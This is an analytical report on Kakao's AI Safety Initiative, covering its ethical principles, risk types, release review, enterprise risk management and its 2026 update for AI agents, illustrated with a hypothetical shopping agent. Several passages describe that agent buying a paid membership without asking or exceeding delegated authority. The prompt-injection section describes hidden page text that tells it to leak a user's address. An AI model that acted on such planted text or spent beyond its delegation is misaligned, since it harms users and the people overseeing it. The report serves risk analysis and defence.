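# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative: principles and risk management process

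## The initiative and its ethical principles

Kakao is a South Korean internet company best known for KakaoTalk, a messenger with 48.95 million monthly users in South Korea in December 2024. Kakao and its affiliates also run services for payments, banking, taxis, maps, music, games and web comics. In its annual report on environmental, social and governance matters (the ESG report), Kakao (2025) reported 2024 revenue of 7.87 trillion won and a staff of 4,028 at the parent company.

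The Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) is the framework Kakao says it uses to identify, assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems. "ASI" here does not mean artificial superintelligence. Kakao announced the initiative at its developer conference on 23 October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. According to Kakao's group report on technology ethics, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the company had set up an AI Safety department in April 2024 to review AI models and services, and in May had joined Google, OpenAI, Samsung and others in a pledge on safe AI at the AI Seoul Summit.

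Kakao ASI has three parts. The first is a set of ethical principles, which Kakao calls "The foundation of AI Safety decision-making". The second is a risk management cycle in which staff identify, assess and respond to risks, repeating these steps from a system's design through its later updates. The third is a governance structure that runs from the AI Safety department through a company-wide risk committee to the CEO. Version 2.0 followed in October 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools, data and permissions of their own.

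There are three kinds of evidence about the framework. Kakao's rules set out what its staff are supposed to do. Its annual reports and press releases describe what the company says it has done. Tests of its models and the findings of outside bodies come closest to showing whether any of the framework works. Kakao itself wrote most of the public record, and press coverage adds little independent evidence because the articles mostly relay an announcement or a conference talk. Relying on Kakao's account matters little when stating its ethical principles, since Kakao is the authority on them, but it matters a good deal for claims about how staff use them.

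### Ten principles in three tiers

The initiative's principles come from the Kakao Group's existing Guideline for Responsible AI, which the group adopted in March 2023 and which now contains ten principles. In 2024 Kakao sorted them into three tiers: a universal principle that expresses a general ethical orientation, an upper tier for principles that respond to new technology and social change, and a middle tier for detailed cases and action plans.

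Social ethics is the only principle at the top. Under it, Kakao commits to keeping all its AI work within the ethics of society and to pursuing the benefit and happiness of humanity. The upper tier, below it, contains inclusivity and human rights. Under inclusivity, developers aim to let everyone use the group's AI on equal terms, whatever their age or disability. Under human rights, they respect those rights throughout development and use, and try to prepare measures for situations in which AI leaves people's rights unprotected.

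The other seven principles make up the middle tier. Non-discrimination and non-bias means guarding against AI that discriminates or makes biased decisions on grounds such as gender, race, origin or religion. (The English wording in Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* describes the AI itself as "wary" of discrimination, but the Korean text clearly gives this duty to the company.) Transparency means continually telling users what the AI in a service is for, how the service uses it and what risks it carries.

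Under the longest of the ten principles, "security, safeguards and independence", developers build a security system that meets legal requirements and protects systems and data from attack and malicious use. They also prepare safety measures for malfunctions and unexpected events, and manage the AI strictly so that nobody inside or outside the company can damage or influence it. The privacy principle requires them to protect users' privacy throughout development and use, with lawful procedures for handling personal data. Under the user protection principle, they build in the safeguards that laws and norms require, try to set up procedures that prevent harm to users' interests, and keep checking that the procedures work.

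Vigilance regarding adverse effects means admitting that AI is imperfect and preparing for social consequences that its designers did not intend, with help from outside experts where necessary. Kakao's English page translates this principle as "The boundary of dysfunction", apparently because the Korean word *gyeonggye* can mean either "boundary" or "vigilance". Under the tenth principle, user autonomy, developers try to keep people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy, and to prevent uses that threaten physical, mental or social safety. It is translated as "user autonomy" in the ESG report, "user subjectivity" on the English page, and "User Agency" in a press release by Kakao (2024).

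The tiers sort the principles by how general they are. They set no order of precedence, so a developer cannot infer that inclusivity overrides privacy because it is a tier higher. There is no tier below the middle one, which Kakao describes as the place for detailed cases and plans. However, each principle in the middle tier is at most three sentences long, and none contains a case.

### From the algorithm charter to SPIRIT

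Kakao's written rules date from January 2018, when it published an algorithm ethics charter that it describes as the first from a Korean company. It added clauses on inclusiveness in August 2019, children and young people in July 2020, and privacy in May 2022. The amended charter on Kakao's *AI Ethics* page has eight clauses, which leaves five from the original: human benefit within social ethics, unbiased results, ethical handling of training data, protection against manipulation, and explanations for users.

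In July 2022 Kakao formed a technology ethics committee with its main affiliates, and in March 2023 the committee turned the charter into the Guideline for Responsible AI, which then had nine principles. The guideline added headings for human rights, user protection and vigilance regarding adverse effects. It no longer had a separate clause on children and young people, though its inclusivity principle still covers equal access regardless of age.

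The charter evidently stayed in use after the guideline revised it, even though Kakao calls the guideline "a full revision" of the charter. Among the group's policies for 2024, Kakao lists the health-care affiliate as having adopted the charter as its technology ethics principles, and the taxi and IT-services affiliates as having adopted both the charter and the guideline.

Kakao added user autonomy as its tenth principle in late 2024, drafting the text in consultation with the Korean Society of AI Ethics. It explained that imperfect technology and users' over-reliance on it had together put lives at risk in some cases. Kakao's report dates the principle to October 2024 in one place and to November in its timeline, perhaps because the company settled the text in October and published it in November. Kakao ASI launched at almost the same time as this change to the principles underlying it,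 so it may have started with nine principles instead of ten.

Kakao made a larger change at its developer conference on 13 October 2026, where Ha Jin-hwa of its AI Safety team presented SPIRIT, a set of six principles, and NORMA, a system for putting them into practice. According to 박 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea article *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리*, Ha argued that every answer from an AI can be fine while the chain of actions connected to it goes wrong. That is the main reason for new rules, since Kakao wrote the earlier ones before it had to judge what agents do.

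Press reports give the names of the six principles without their full wording, so a comparison with the ten can only go by name.

| SPIRIT (2026) | Closest match among the ten |
|---|---|
| Safety | Security, safeguards and independence |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Inclusion | Inclusivity; perhaps non-discrimination and non-bias |
| Responsibility | No namesake; user protection and vigilance regarding adverse effects come nearest |
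| User autonomy | User autonomy |
| Transparency and reliability | Transparency, with reliability new as a heading |

Social ethics and human rights, the most general of the ten, have no counterpart in the list. Kakao may have moved them instead of dropping them. According to the Financial News article *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게…카카오, 윤리 원칙 마련* (최, 2026), Kakao built the new system on South Korea's national AI ethics principles of August 2026, which consist of three values and seven principles, and then adapted them to its own services. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) lists the three values as human dignity, the common good and sustainability, and notes that the national principles are not binding. The first two values cover much of the same ground as human rights and social ethics. Ha also said that Kakao puts human dignity at the centre. The six names do not mention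 children either, but Kakao plans to include risks to them in the checklist that goes with SPIRIT.

It is less clear whether SPIRIT is in force. On 13 October Ha said that SPIRIT, NORMA and the checklist were in the closing stage of internal and external review. 박 (2026) reported in *"AI 에이전트 확산 대응"…카카오, 윤리 원칙·이행 가이드 공개* that Kakao announced on 15 October that it had finished the principles and the guide in early October with a panel of outside advisers. A photograph in 최's article shows the advisers and Kakao staff marking the occasion on 2 October. These accounts are not entirely consistent. The advisers may have approved the text by 2 October while some internal checks continued, but the announcement does not confirm this.

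By 15 October, Kakao was publicly presenting SPIRIT as its new ethical principles, with the checklist due to take effect before the end of the year. This is adoption in a loose sense, but the reports mention no formal vote and no date on which the principles take effect, and they do not describe the ten earlier principles as withdrawn. 박 lists the 2023 guideline and the later addition of user autonomy as steps in the company's history, which is compatible with replacement but does not establish it. The ten principles belong to the whole Kakao Group, while the coverage describes SPIRIT as Kakao's standard for its own services, so the affiliates could go on using the guideline. Given what happened to the 2018 charter, a period with both sets in use seems more likely than an immediate switch. As of mid-October 2026, the ten were still the only principles Kakao had published in full as the basis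 of Kakao ASI.

### How far the principles can guide a decision

Some of the ten principles set duties that another person could check. Suppose a team is about to release a shopping assistant inside KakaoTalk. For transparency, a reviewer can open the service and see whether it tells users that an AI picks the products, for what purpose and with what risks. For security, the reviewer can ask for the plan for malfunctions. The team should also have written procedures for privacy and user protection, and a record of testing whether the user protection procedures work.

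Other principles do not settle what the team should do. If the assistant serves older users worse than younger ones, inclusivity and non-discrimination are reasons to care about the gap, but they do not specify how large a gap should stop the release. User autonomy is a reason to worry about people who consult the assistant before every purchase, but it does not specify whether to add a warning, set a limit or redesign the feature. The difference mostly shows in Kakao's verbs. A team can satisfy a principle that says Kakao will "pursue", "strive" or be "wary" just by trying, while a promise to "inform", "establish" or "check" includes something to verify.

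Kakao's firmest duties tend to be those the law already imposes. Kakao ties its security system to legal requirements, its privacy procedures to the relevant laws, and its user protection to policies that laws and norms require. The principles add only a little beyond the law, chiefly promises to keep users informed about risks and to keep checking that safeguards work.

Under its transparency principle, Kakao promises to explain its use of AI in good faith only "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness". Kakao's algorithm charter, which predates the guideline, had nearly the same wording. Read narrowly, the limit is reasonable: a company can tell users that an AI ranks products without publishing the ranking model, and full disclosure could help people game the system. But the principle contains no test for what counts as harm to competitiveness and names nobody outside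 the company to decide. A company also has the strongest commercial reason to withhold the explanations that users would most want, such as why the assistant favours certain sellers. The press reports do not give the wording needed to tell whether SPIRIT keeps the limit.

After adopting the guideline, Kakao built a self-assessment tool of 63 questions so that, as the company put it, the nine principles would not remain at the stage of declaration. South Korea's draft national principles raised a similar concern. 김 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"*, reported that civil society groups wanted procedures for redress and that industry wanted concrete guidance for companies. At the October 2026 conference, Ha spoke of moving beyond declarations to a system of risk review across the whole life of an AI service. Ha added that Kakao would have to rewrite standards that do not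 work in practice and widen its checks when unforeseen harm appears.

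## What the framework prescribes: classifying, assessing and reducing risk

Kakao's ethical principles set out what its staff should care about. The risk management cycle in Kakao ASI is meant to turn those principles into decisions about AI systems. For this cycle, Kakao sorts risks by whether an AI or a human caused them, because it believes this helps staff set priorities and prepare a response quickly.

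### Four types of risk

Kakao's 2024 ESG report classifies AI risks as technical or ethical. Technical risks belong to the AI system itself and include everything to do with its reliability and performance. Ethical risks arise when someone violates ethical principles while developing, deploying or using the system, and may infringe people's rights and dignity. Kakao divides technical risks into short-term (model limitations) and long-term (model autonomy), and ethical risks into intentional (malicious use) and unintentional (negligence).

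To see how the four types differ, suppose Kakao let a shopping assistant in KakaoTalk place orders and pay for them with the user's stored card.

| Type | Kakao's definition, in short | Hypothetical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model limitations | The system produces incomplete or inaccurate results | The agent tells a user with a nut allergy that a snack contains no nuts, when it does |
| Model autonomy | The system behaves unpredictably as it becomes more advanced | A user asks for the cheapest headphones, and the agent buys a paid membership to get the members' discount |
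| Malicious use | Someone uses the system for unethical purposes, with malicious intent | A fraudster takes over an account and tells the agent to buy gift vouchers |
| Negligence | Carelessness or poor management causes harm without malice | A developer forgets to turn off a test setting that lets the agent pay without asking |

The label "long-term" quickly became outdated. An agent that buys an unwanted membership is an ordinary product risk in 2026, and Kakao's version 2.0 is largely about failures of this sort. A team that took the label to mean that testing for them could wait would have started too late.

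Kakao also gives two definitions of an ethical risk, and they can conflict. Its framework page classifies risks by who caused them, while its ESG report says an ethical risk is one that violates ethical principles. Suppose the shopping agent learns from its training data to show women cheaper goods than men. This looks like a technical risk under the first definition, since it came from the model and nobody intended it. But it also breaks the principle of non-discrimination, which makes it an ethical risk under the second. It might even count as negligence if the developers should have checked the data. Kakao describes learned bias as an important problem that companies must deal with, but does not assign it to a type.

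The 2024 classification has no top-level category for security or social harm. Security is covered partly under malicious use and partly by the principle on security, safeguards and independence. Kakao's self-check questionnaire for teams building generative AI services also covers security and personal data from the design stage. The principles address social concerns, as does the Checklist for Safe AI, a self-assessment form that service teams complete before launch. The checklist has items on social ethics and service quality at each of its four stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model development and implementation, and operation and monitoring.

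This arrangement has gaps. A thief who copies order histories from a poorly protected server has not used the AI system, so the theft is hard to describe as malicious use of AI, though Kakao's ordinary security work should cover it. Social harms are harder to classify. If the shopping agent works as intended and millions of people stop comparing products for themselves, there is no inaccurate result, unpredictable behaviour or bad intent. A reviewer could call it negligence, but only after deciding that someone should have prevented it. The principle of user autonomy is a much better guide to this kind of harm than any of the four types.

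### From identification to release

At the identification step, staff list the ways a system could cause harm. Kakao's four types can serve as prompts for asking what the model might get wrong, what it might do unexpectedly, who might abuse it, and what people might overlook. A sensible team would also go through every action the shopping agent can take, since searching for headphones and paying for them carry very different risks.

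Staff then assess each risk with methods such as safety benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring method, so it is good for comparing versions of a model. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail, and can reveal problems that benchmarks miss. In a ZDNet Korea article on Kakao's safety measures for agents, 박 described the company's earlier benchmark work as largely manual, with staff prompting each model, collecting the responses and scoring the risks themselves. Kakao later built an evaluation platform because the number of models and services had grown.

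Each risk is rated low, moderate or high. When a risk is high, staff retrain the model or add control mechanisms, then reassess the risk. Kakao allows release only once the rating has fallen to moderate or low and the ERM Committee and the CEO have approved.

The unwanted membership illustrates this, with invented numbers. Testers give the agent 200 shopping tasks in which a paid membership would lower the price, and it buys one without asking in 30 of them. Red-teamers find that this happens more often when a seller's page has a countdown. Reviewers rate the risk as high because the agent spends users' money on something they did not request, and many users might not notice for months.

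The team could retrain the model on examples in which the agent stops and asks. This should make the mistake rarer, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will always ask. The team could also change the payment tool to block any item the user has not confirmed. That control works even when the model makes the wrong choice, and it is probably the better first step for payments. It can still fail if a seller bundles the membership with the headphones as a single item.

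The testers then repeat the assessment, preferably with some new tasks, because a retrained model may have learned the old ones. Suppose the agent now buys an unwanted membership in 2 tasks out of 200. If staff rate that risk as moderate, the agent can go to the approval stage. But a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 unwanted memberships for every 100,000 orders of this kind. The real rate might be lower, since the testers chose tasks likely to cause this mistake, or higher if sellers learned to exploit the agent's weakness.

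Neither the ESG report nor the framework page gives thresholds for the three ratings, so it is unclear whether 1% is moderate or high. They also do not explain how staff should weigh the likelihood of a harm against its severity, whether a team must reduce a moderate risk, or whether five moderate risks together could stop a release. Some of these details may be in internal documents or a later publication. Lee (2026), in *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report*, reported that Kakao's newer sustainability report came out on 24 June 2026 and includes its work on AI safety.

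The lack of thresholds matters because the rating decides whether a product can launch, and a team with a deadline has a reason to argue for "moderate" rather than "high". Fixed numbers would not suit every risk, since a 1% error rate is tolerable for gift-wrap suggestions but dangerous for allergy information. Still, Kakao could publish a few worked examples, or a minimum standard for harms involving health, money or children, without revealing much about its products.

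### Repeating the cycle after launch

Kakao repeats the cycle during design, development, testing, deployment, monitoring and updating, according to The Asia Business Daily. This is sensible because staff learn different things about the same risk at each stage.

At the design stage, the shopping agent's team can decide that the agent may search freely, must ask before paying and may never start a subscription. According to 박, Ha Jin-hwa made a similar argument at the October 2026 conference, saying that teams should settle the data, permissions and points of human oversight for each action at the planning and design stage. Those limits then become the standard for development and testing, and make it clearer what to check before launch.

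During development, the team builds the limits into the model and its tools, and during testing it checks whether they work. At deployment, somebody needs to confirm that the live settings match the tested ones, which would catch the forgotten test setting in the negligence example. Monitoring could then reveal a rise in refund requests for memberships. An update might replace the model or let the agent book travel as well, and the old rating would then be a poor guide to the new system.

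Kakao describes the release decision in far more detail than anything that happens afterwards. The AI Safety department must continue research and monitoring and update the Kakao ASI framework when it identifies new risks, but this duty does not extend to reassessing particular services. The risk management cycle is meant to repeat, but Kakao's account of it does not specify how many complaints, what kind of incident or how large an update should trigger a reassessment of a released service. It also sets no maximum time between assessments.

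### Prompt injection and the question of origin

Prompt injection is a good test of whether sorting risks by human or AI origin is useful. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of doing its task. For example, a seller might put invisible text on a product page telling any shopping agent to choose that product and send the seller the user's home address.

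Malicious use seems the natural category because the seller is human and malicious. The attack also involves a technical weakness, since it works only because the model treats text on a web page as a command. The harm depends on how much access the agent has, so negligence also played a part if its developers let it share addresses with any seller without a check. All three descriptions are correct, and Kakao has not specified whether one risk can belong to several types.

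Kakao attributes prompt injection to humans when it describes its guardrail models, the separate models that screen conversations for risky content. It lists prompt injection as a "malicious user prompt attack", along with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its rules. That description fits when the user is the attacker, but in the shopping example the user is the victim and has typed an innocent request. Screening only the user's prompt would miss the attack, because the malicious instructions arrive later, from the product page.

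Origin is still useful for deciding whom to hold responsible. Kakao could remove the dishonest seller from its marketplace, and it should not punish the user. Origin is much less useful for choosing a safeguard, though Kakao hopes the classification will speed up that choice. Banning one seller does not prevent another from doing the same thing. The more durable measures are to separate instructions from web content as well as possible, limit what the agent can disclose, and have it ask the user before sending personal data to anyone.

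The four types can still serve as a checklist for identifying risks, since a careful reviewer who starts from any of the three relevant types should eventually find this attack. Classification becomes a problem if Kakao assigns each risk to only one type and uses that type to choose tests or owners. Allowing several types per risk would solve most of this problem.

### Version 2.0 and the risks of agents

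Version 2.0 is still based on the ethical principles and keeps the three-step cycle, but changes how risks are classified and tested. According to 박, Kakao now defines three types of risk, five risks and twelve detailed risks. It is preparing a separate evaluation scenario for each risk, along with guidance on technical measures. The press coverage does not name the types or risks, so it is unclear whether Kakao still separates technical risks from ethical ones.

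Scenarios suit agents better than single prompts do. A tester can ask a chatbot for something harmful and judge the reply. To test the shopping agent, the tester needs a user's request, a set of shops, a payment tool and perhaps a dishonest seller. The tester then has to follow everything the agent does, because steps that are harmless on their own, such as opening a membership page and making a routine payment of 5,000 won, can add up to a purchase the user never wanted.

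Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads Kakao's AI Safety team, said at the conference that checking the output is enough for a conversational AI, but an agent also needs a mechanism that detects, at each stage, whether it has gone beyond the authority delegated to it. As of 13 October 2026, Kakao planned to build such measures and apply them to its services as soon as possible.

Working out what the user has delegated will be the difficult part. A spending limit is easy to enforce. If the user has allowed 50,000 won, the payment tool can reject anything higher. A request such as "find my mother something nice" is much vaguer. Adding gift wrap is probably fine, but subscribing to monthly flower deliveries probably is not, even though the agent's permission to pay could cover both. To catch the subscription, a permissions check would also have to compare the action with what the user wanted. Asking the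 user about every small decision would avoid this problem but remove most of the reason for having an agent.

Kakao also divides the risks of autonomous agents into five areas. Press reports name these areas but don't define them in detail, so the questions in this table are an interpretation. They again use the example of the hypothetical shopping agent.

| Area | A question for the shopping agent |
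|---|---|
| Control | Can the user interrupt a purchase, and can Kakao shut the agent down in an emergency? |
| Goals | Is the agent still looking for the cheapest headphones, or has it started to pursue something else? |
| Permissions | What can it buy, and which personal data can it open? |
| Reference resources | Which product pages, reviews and records does it rely on, and could someone have tampered with them? |
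| Interactions | What could go wrong when it deals with a seller's own agent? |

The Korean name for the control area translates more closely as "who holds the initiative in control", which suggests a concern with whether people can still direct the agent. 최 reported that Kakao links the five areas to safeguards including human oversight, emergency controls, limits on permissions and data protection. Kakao has in mind cases such as an agent departing from the user's instructions or opening information beyond its permitted range.

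These areas deal with prompt injection better than the 2024 types do. The hidden text falls under reference resources, the agent's new aim under goals, and its ability to send out an address under permissions. A reviewer can apply all three, and each suggests a place for a safeguard. The areas are less suited to ordinary mistakes. An agent can give a wrong answer about nuts in a snack even when it stays within its permissions, the goal is correct and the user has full control, so Kakao would still need to test for model limitations.

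The five areas may be the five risks in version 2.0, but Kim presented the counts and Ha presented the areas in separate talks, and neither press account connects them. The areas could also be a parallel scheme for the new ethics checklist. That checklist has three steps: staff record a service's attributes, screen it for risks, and then check and judge the relevant controls. 박 reported that the checklist also helps staff deal with conflicts between control and ease of use. For risks to children, Kakao plans to draw on the "5Cs", a classification of online risks from the OECD and UNICEF.

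### Comparison with Naver

Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its own framework four months before Kakao. The NAVER (2024) AI Safety Framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse includes using AI to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise turning it against its original purpose. Kakao's classification is much closer to everyday products. A false answer about allergens or an unwanted membership would not count as loss of control under Naver's definition.

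Naver is more specific about when to assess. It aims to evaluate its most capable AI systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. It suggests that the amount of computing used in training can indicate capability. This measure is rough, since better training methods can improve a model without more computing, but it gives staff a reason to start an evaluation even if nobody has noticed a problem.

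For misuse, Naver sorts systems by whether their purpose is general or special and by how much they need safety guardrails:

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

In its accompanying press release, Naver was a little less strict about the last case, saying it would withhold any system that needed extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risks. Naver does not put numbers on "low" and "high" either, so its staff have as much room for judgement here as Kakao's do. Naver also has the useful option of restricting a system to certain users, while Kakao's published rule covers only whether to release it.

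Both companies have since extended their frameworks from models to services. Naver published version 2.0 of its framework in July 2026, according to the Newsway article *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로* (유, 2026). It has 110 detailed risk items and covers a service from planning through operation after launch. Kakao's twelve detailed risks may be just as broad in scope, because one broad item can cover as much as ten specific ones. It is unclear whether Naver kept the three-month and sixfold triggers in the new version.

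Kakao would benefit from adding triggers of this kind, but a measure of model performance would not be enough for agents. The shopping agent becomes much riskier when it gains access to payments, even if the model behind it has not changed. Requiring a new assessment whenever an agent gains a tool or permission would cover this case, and it would be easier to apply than a rule about a sixfold improvement.

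## What Kakao reports doing: review before release and enterprise risk management

Kakao requires any department that builds an AI service to put it through a risk review before using or launching it. Kakao describes this review in its 2024 ESG report, and Kim Kyung-hoon outlined much the same procedure at the October 2026 conference. Both accounts show how Kakao has organised the review, but they are weaker evidence of how well staff carry it out, because neither describes a real service going through it. This section therefore uses the hypothetical shopping agent as its example again.

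### From request to final opinion

The agent's team completes Kakao's self-check questionnaire, applies to the AI Safety department for review, and meets the reviewers to explain how the service works. AI Safety consults the teams for privacy, legal matters, security, external affairs, and PR and branding. According to 박, Kim said AI Safety acts as the hub of a task force with existing teams because no single department can identify AI risks and judge them in advance.

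Kakao does not specify what each team examines, but most of them would have something to review in the shopping agent. Privacy staff could ask which past orders the agent can read. Lawyers would want to know who pays when it buys the wrong thing, and security staff could test whether it follows instructions hidden on a product page. The role of PR and branding is less obvious. They might protect users by stopping Kakao from advertising the agent as more reliable than it is, but they might also draw the review's attention towards whatever would look worst in the news.

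AI Safety sends the team its opinion and the results of its safety assessment. The team changes the service, for example by making the agent ask before it buys a membership, and repeats this step if necessary. AI Safety then gives a final opinion. According to 박, AI Safety reports to a higher level of the company once the risk has reached an acceptable level.

The procedure can end there for a tool that only Kakao's staff will use. The team must make the changes AI Safety considers necessary, and the initial meeting appears to be optional in Kakao's flow chart. For a public service, the team must also submit the Checklist for Safe AI, the ERM Committee must review and approve the service, and top management must give final confirmation.

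A shorter route for internal tools makes sense, since Kakao can train the people who use them and withdraw a bad tool quickly. But a tool with few users can still be risky. One that helps staff answer complaints might read thousands of customers' messages, and a mistake could harm customers who never knew the tool existed. The Kakao Group also has a policy on staff use of generative AI, which covers security, copyright and checking AI-generated material. That policy is probably more useful to an employee drafting an email with a chatbot than to a team building an internal tool.

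### Three levels of authority

The AI Safety department identifies and assesses risks, works on the response and shares the results. The ERM Committee reviews those results and determines which issues need a decision from management. The CEO approves the release. Kakao says the three levels are meant to verify that the evaluation results and countermeasures are appropriate, so the committee and the CEO are supposed to question AI Safety's work as well as receive it.

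It is less clear what the CEO approves. In its account of Kakao ASI, Kakao says that releasing a *model* needs final approval from management and the CEO. In its account of the service review, it says that a *service* needs "Final Confirmation of the C-suite", meaning the company's top executives. One model can support many services. If the CEO approved a language model for a chatbot in March and a team used it for the shopping agent in June, the March approval would be little evidence that the agent can make payments safely. The service review should cover that, but Kakao does not explain how the two approvals relate.

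All three levels belong to management and sit below the board, and the ERM Committee answers directly to the CEO. According to Kakao's sustainability website, the board's ESG Committee is responsible for reviewing and approving non-financial risks. The ERM Committee reports important matters to the ESG Committee, the Audit Committee or the full board, and in 2024 it reported its annual activities to the board. The ESG Committee received training on Kakao ASI in December 2024.

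Directors should therefore know enough to ask about AI risk in general. The published procedure doesn't give them a vote on individual services, which is normal for a company of this size. More importantly, it gives AI Safety no way to take an objection past the CEO. If the CEO wanted to release the shopping agent before a holiday and AI Safety still rated it high-risk, Kakao's rule would forbid the release, but the CEO would have both the strongest reason to make an exception and the final say.

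### AI risk in the company-wide system

Kakao's enterprise risk management (ERM) covers far more than AI, with 14 risk categories ranging from exchange rates and tax to climate change and the conduct of executives. Senior leaders from each department form the ERM Support Division. Every week they identify and assess risks in their areas, and they report them to the ERM Committee as needed. The committee also meets weekly to decide how to respond, with a faster route for urgent matters.

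Staff rate each risk by scale and frequency. Scale includes possible losses and the effects on Kakao's strategy and reputation. Frequency includes how often the problem has happened and how likely it is to happen again. The rating determines which risks count as key risks and who manages them. The Support Division reviews the plan for each risk weekly until the risk is resolved, and tells the committee if the risk's size or owner changes.

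This system covers AI mainly under technology ethics, a category that also includes cloud computing and blockchain. Kakao lists Kakao ASI, the checklist and its guardrail model as responses to risks in that category. However, an AI failure can easily fall under other categories too. If hidden instructions caused the shopping agent to send a user's address to a dishonest seller, the disclosure would be a privacy risk and the instructions would be an information security risk. An unwanted membership would fall under user protection, which covers technical defects that inconvenience users or infringe their rights.

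Because of this overlap, an AI service can benefit from the impact assessments that privacy staff already carry out early in a service's development, and from the committee of outside experts that reviews Kakao's privacy policies. But three departments could each see a small problem without anyone considering the problems together. Kakao assigns each key risk to a manager, which should help if staff recognise that the three problems have one cause.

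The weekly reviews could also fill part of the gap that Kakao ASI leaves after launch. If refund requests rose, the shopping department could report the increase, and the ERM Committee could keep asking about it until the department fixed the agent. This depends on department leaders reporting problems with their own products. They are well placed to notice such problems but may prefer to fix them without telling the committee.

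### Two ratings with no published conversion

Kakao ASI and ERM both produce a risk rating, but they start from different evidence and lead to different decisions.

| | Kakao ASI | Enterprise risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI model or service | Any significant risk to the company |
| Evidence | Benchmarks, red-teaming and other tests | Scale of the effect, past frequency and future likelihood |
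| Result | Low, moderate or high | A risk level, and an owner for each key risk |
| Decision | Whether the system can be released | How much control the risk needs |

Kakao has published no rule for converting a Kakao ASI risk rating into an enterprise risk management (ERM) rating. A "moderate" result in Kakao ASI could be a key risk for the company or too small to mention, and the ERM Committee apparently has to decide case by case.

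The difference could affect decisions. If the 1,000 unwanted memberships in the earlier example were 5,000 won each, users would lose 5 million won, less than a millionth of Kakao's 2024 revenue. That would be a negligible financial loss for the company, but it might still rate highly as a reputational risk, because an AI that spends users' money without asking could easily attract press coverage. Harm that attracts less attention would be easier to miss. If the agent regularly misread requests from a small group of users with disabilities, it could harm them seriously while having little effect on Kakao's finances and public image.

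In its list of long-term risks, Kakao similarly warns that bias and hate speech could reduce trust in its technology and lead to a loss of competitiveness or serious reputational damage. This is normal in a report written partly for shareholders, and human rights has its own category in ERM. But a committee used to thinking about losses to the company needs a separate measure of harm to users. Kakao ASI could provide one if it defined its three ratings by the severity of harm and the number of people affected.

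New products have no history from which to measure a risk's frequency. The committee can instead estimate its future likelihood, and AI Safety's test results are the obvious source for this. Even a simple rule would help, such as treating any AI risk that AI Safety initially rated high as a key risk for six months after launch.

### The Checklist for Safe AI

The checklist is the main document that connects the group's ethical principles to a public release. It covers seven items, including bias and transparency, across its four stages. Kakao has not published the questions in the pages describing the checklist, so the ones here are examples of what a team might ask about the shopping agent:

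- **Planning and design:** Should the agent be able to pay at all, and who could it disadvantage?
- **Data collection and processing:** Do the shopping records over-represent some groups, and did Kakao obtain them lawfully?
- **Model development and implementation:** Does the agent give equally good results to different users, and does it disclose that an AI chose the products?
- **Operation and monitoring:** Who reads the complaints, and who can switch the agent off?

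The checklist draws on outside sources as well as Kakao's own principles. In a press release on a United Nations forum, Kakao (2025) named the AI human rights impact assessment tool of South Korea's National Human Rights Commission as a key reference. This should help a team think about people other than its customers. In 2025, Kakao also developed a separate checklist on protecting children and young people. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025), it draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a UNICEF assessment method and a Korean regulator's self-inspection standards.

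The checklist's value depends on how honestly and carefully the team answers. Another limitation is that the team completes it before launch, when it can describe its plans for operation and monitoring but cannot yet know whether they work. Asking the same questions again after three months of use would be an easy improvement.

Kakao gives two accounts of where the completed form goes. In the service review, the team submits it when seeking approval from the ERM Committee. In the description of group policy, each affiliate completes it under the head of technology ethics, obtains a legal review and its CEO's approval, and then submits it to the Kakao Group Tech Ethics Subcommittee. Both accounts can be true if the first describes approval inside Kakao and the second describes how the group collects forms from all its companies. In that case, the subcommittee receives the form too late to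 approve the release, but it could still object or look for problems shared by several affiliates.

### NORMA and the new checklist

In an article on Kakao's new ethics standards, 박 describes NORMA, the system for applying SPIRIT, as a series of stages for managing and carrying out complex tasks on the basis of shared responsibility. The national principles behind it also call on users, government and society, as well as developers, to take part in responsible AI use (정, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*). The coverage does not list NORMA's stages. Ha Jin-hwa's aim that no employee should have to make ethical and risk judgements alone is sensible, but shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible unless each stage has a named owner.

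The AI ethics implementation checklist is more concrete and has three steps. For the shopping agent, the team would probably first record the service's attributes, including its ability to spend money, read personal data and deal with outside sellers. Screening would then identify risks such as unauthorised purchases and tampered product pages. Finally, someone would check the relevant controls, perhaps a spending limit and an emergency stop, and judge whether they are good enough. A tool that only suggests emoticons would have fewer risky attributes and need fewer controls.

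This is a better design for agents than four fixed stages, because the checks depend on what the service can do. According to 최, Kakao's safety, privacy, security and service teams examined whether the new guide was practical, and seven outside advisers checked it against Korean and international norms. It is unclear whether the new checklist will replace the Checklist for Safe AI or be used alongside it. It is also unclear whether AI Safety or the service team will make the final decision on controls.

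The new checklist is due by the end of 2026. As of early December, there seems to have been no announcement that teams had begun using it, so for now it is better treated as a plan.

### How many services get a full review?

The 2024 ESG report suggests that every service is reviewed. Kim gave a more cautious account in October 2026. According to 박's summary, Kakao releases services after its company-wide risk organisation approves them, but putting every service through this process is not easy. Kakao therefore distributes guidelines in advance to reduce risk. They include the Checklist for Safe AI, the policy on staff use of generative AI, and guidelines on developing generative AI services, transparency and the safe use of AI in development.

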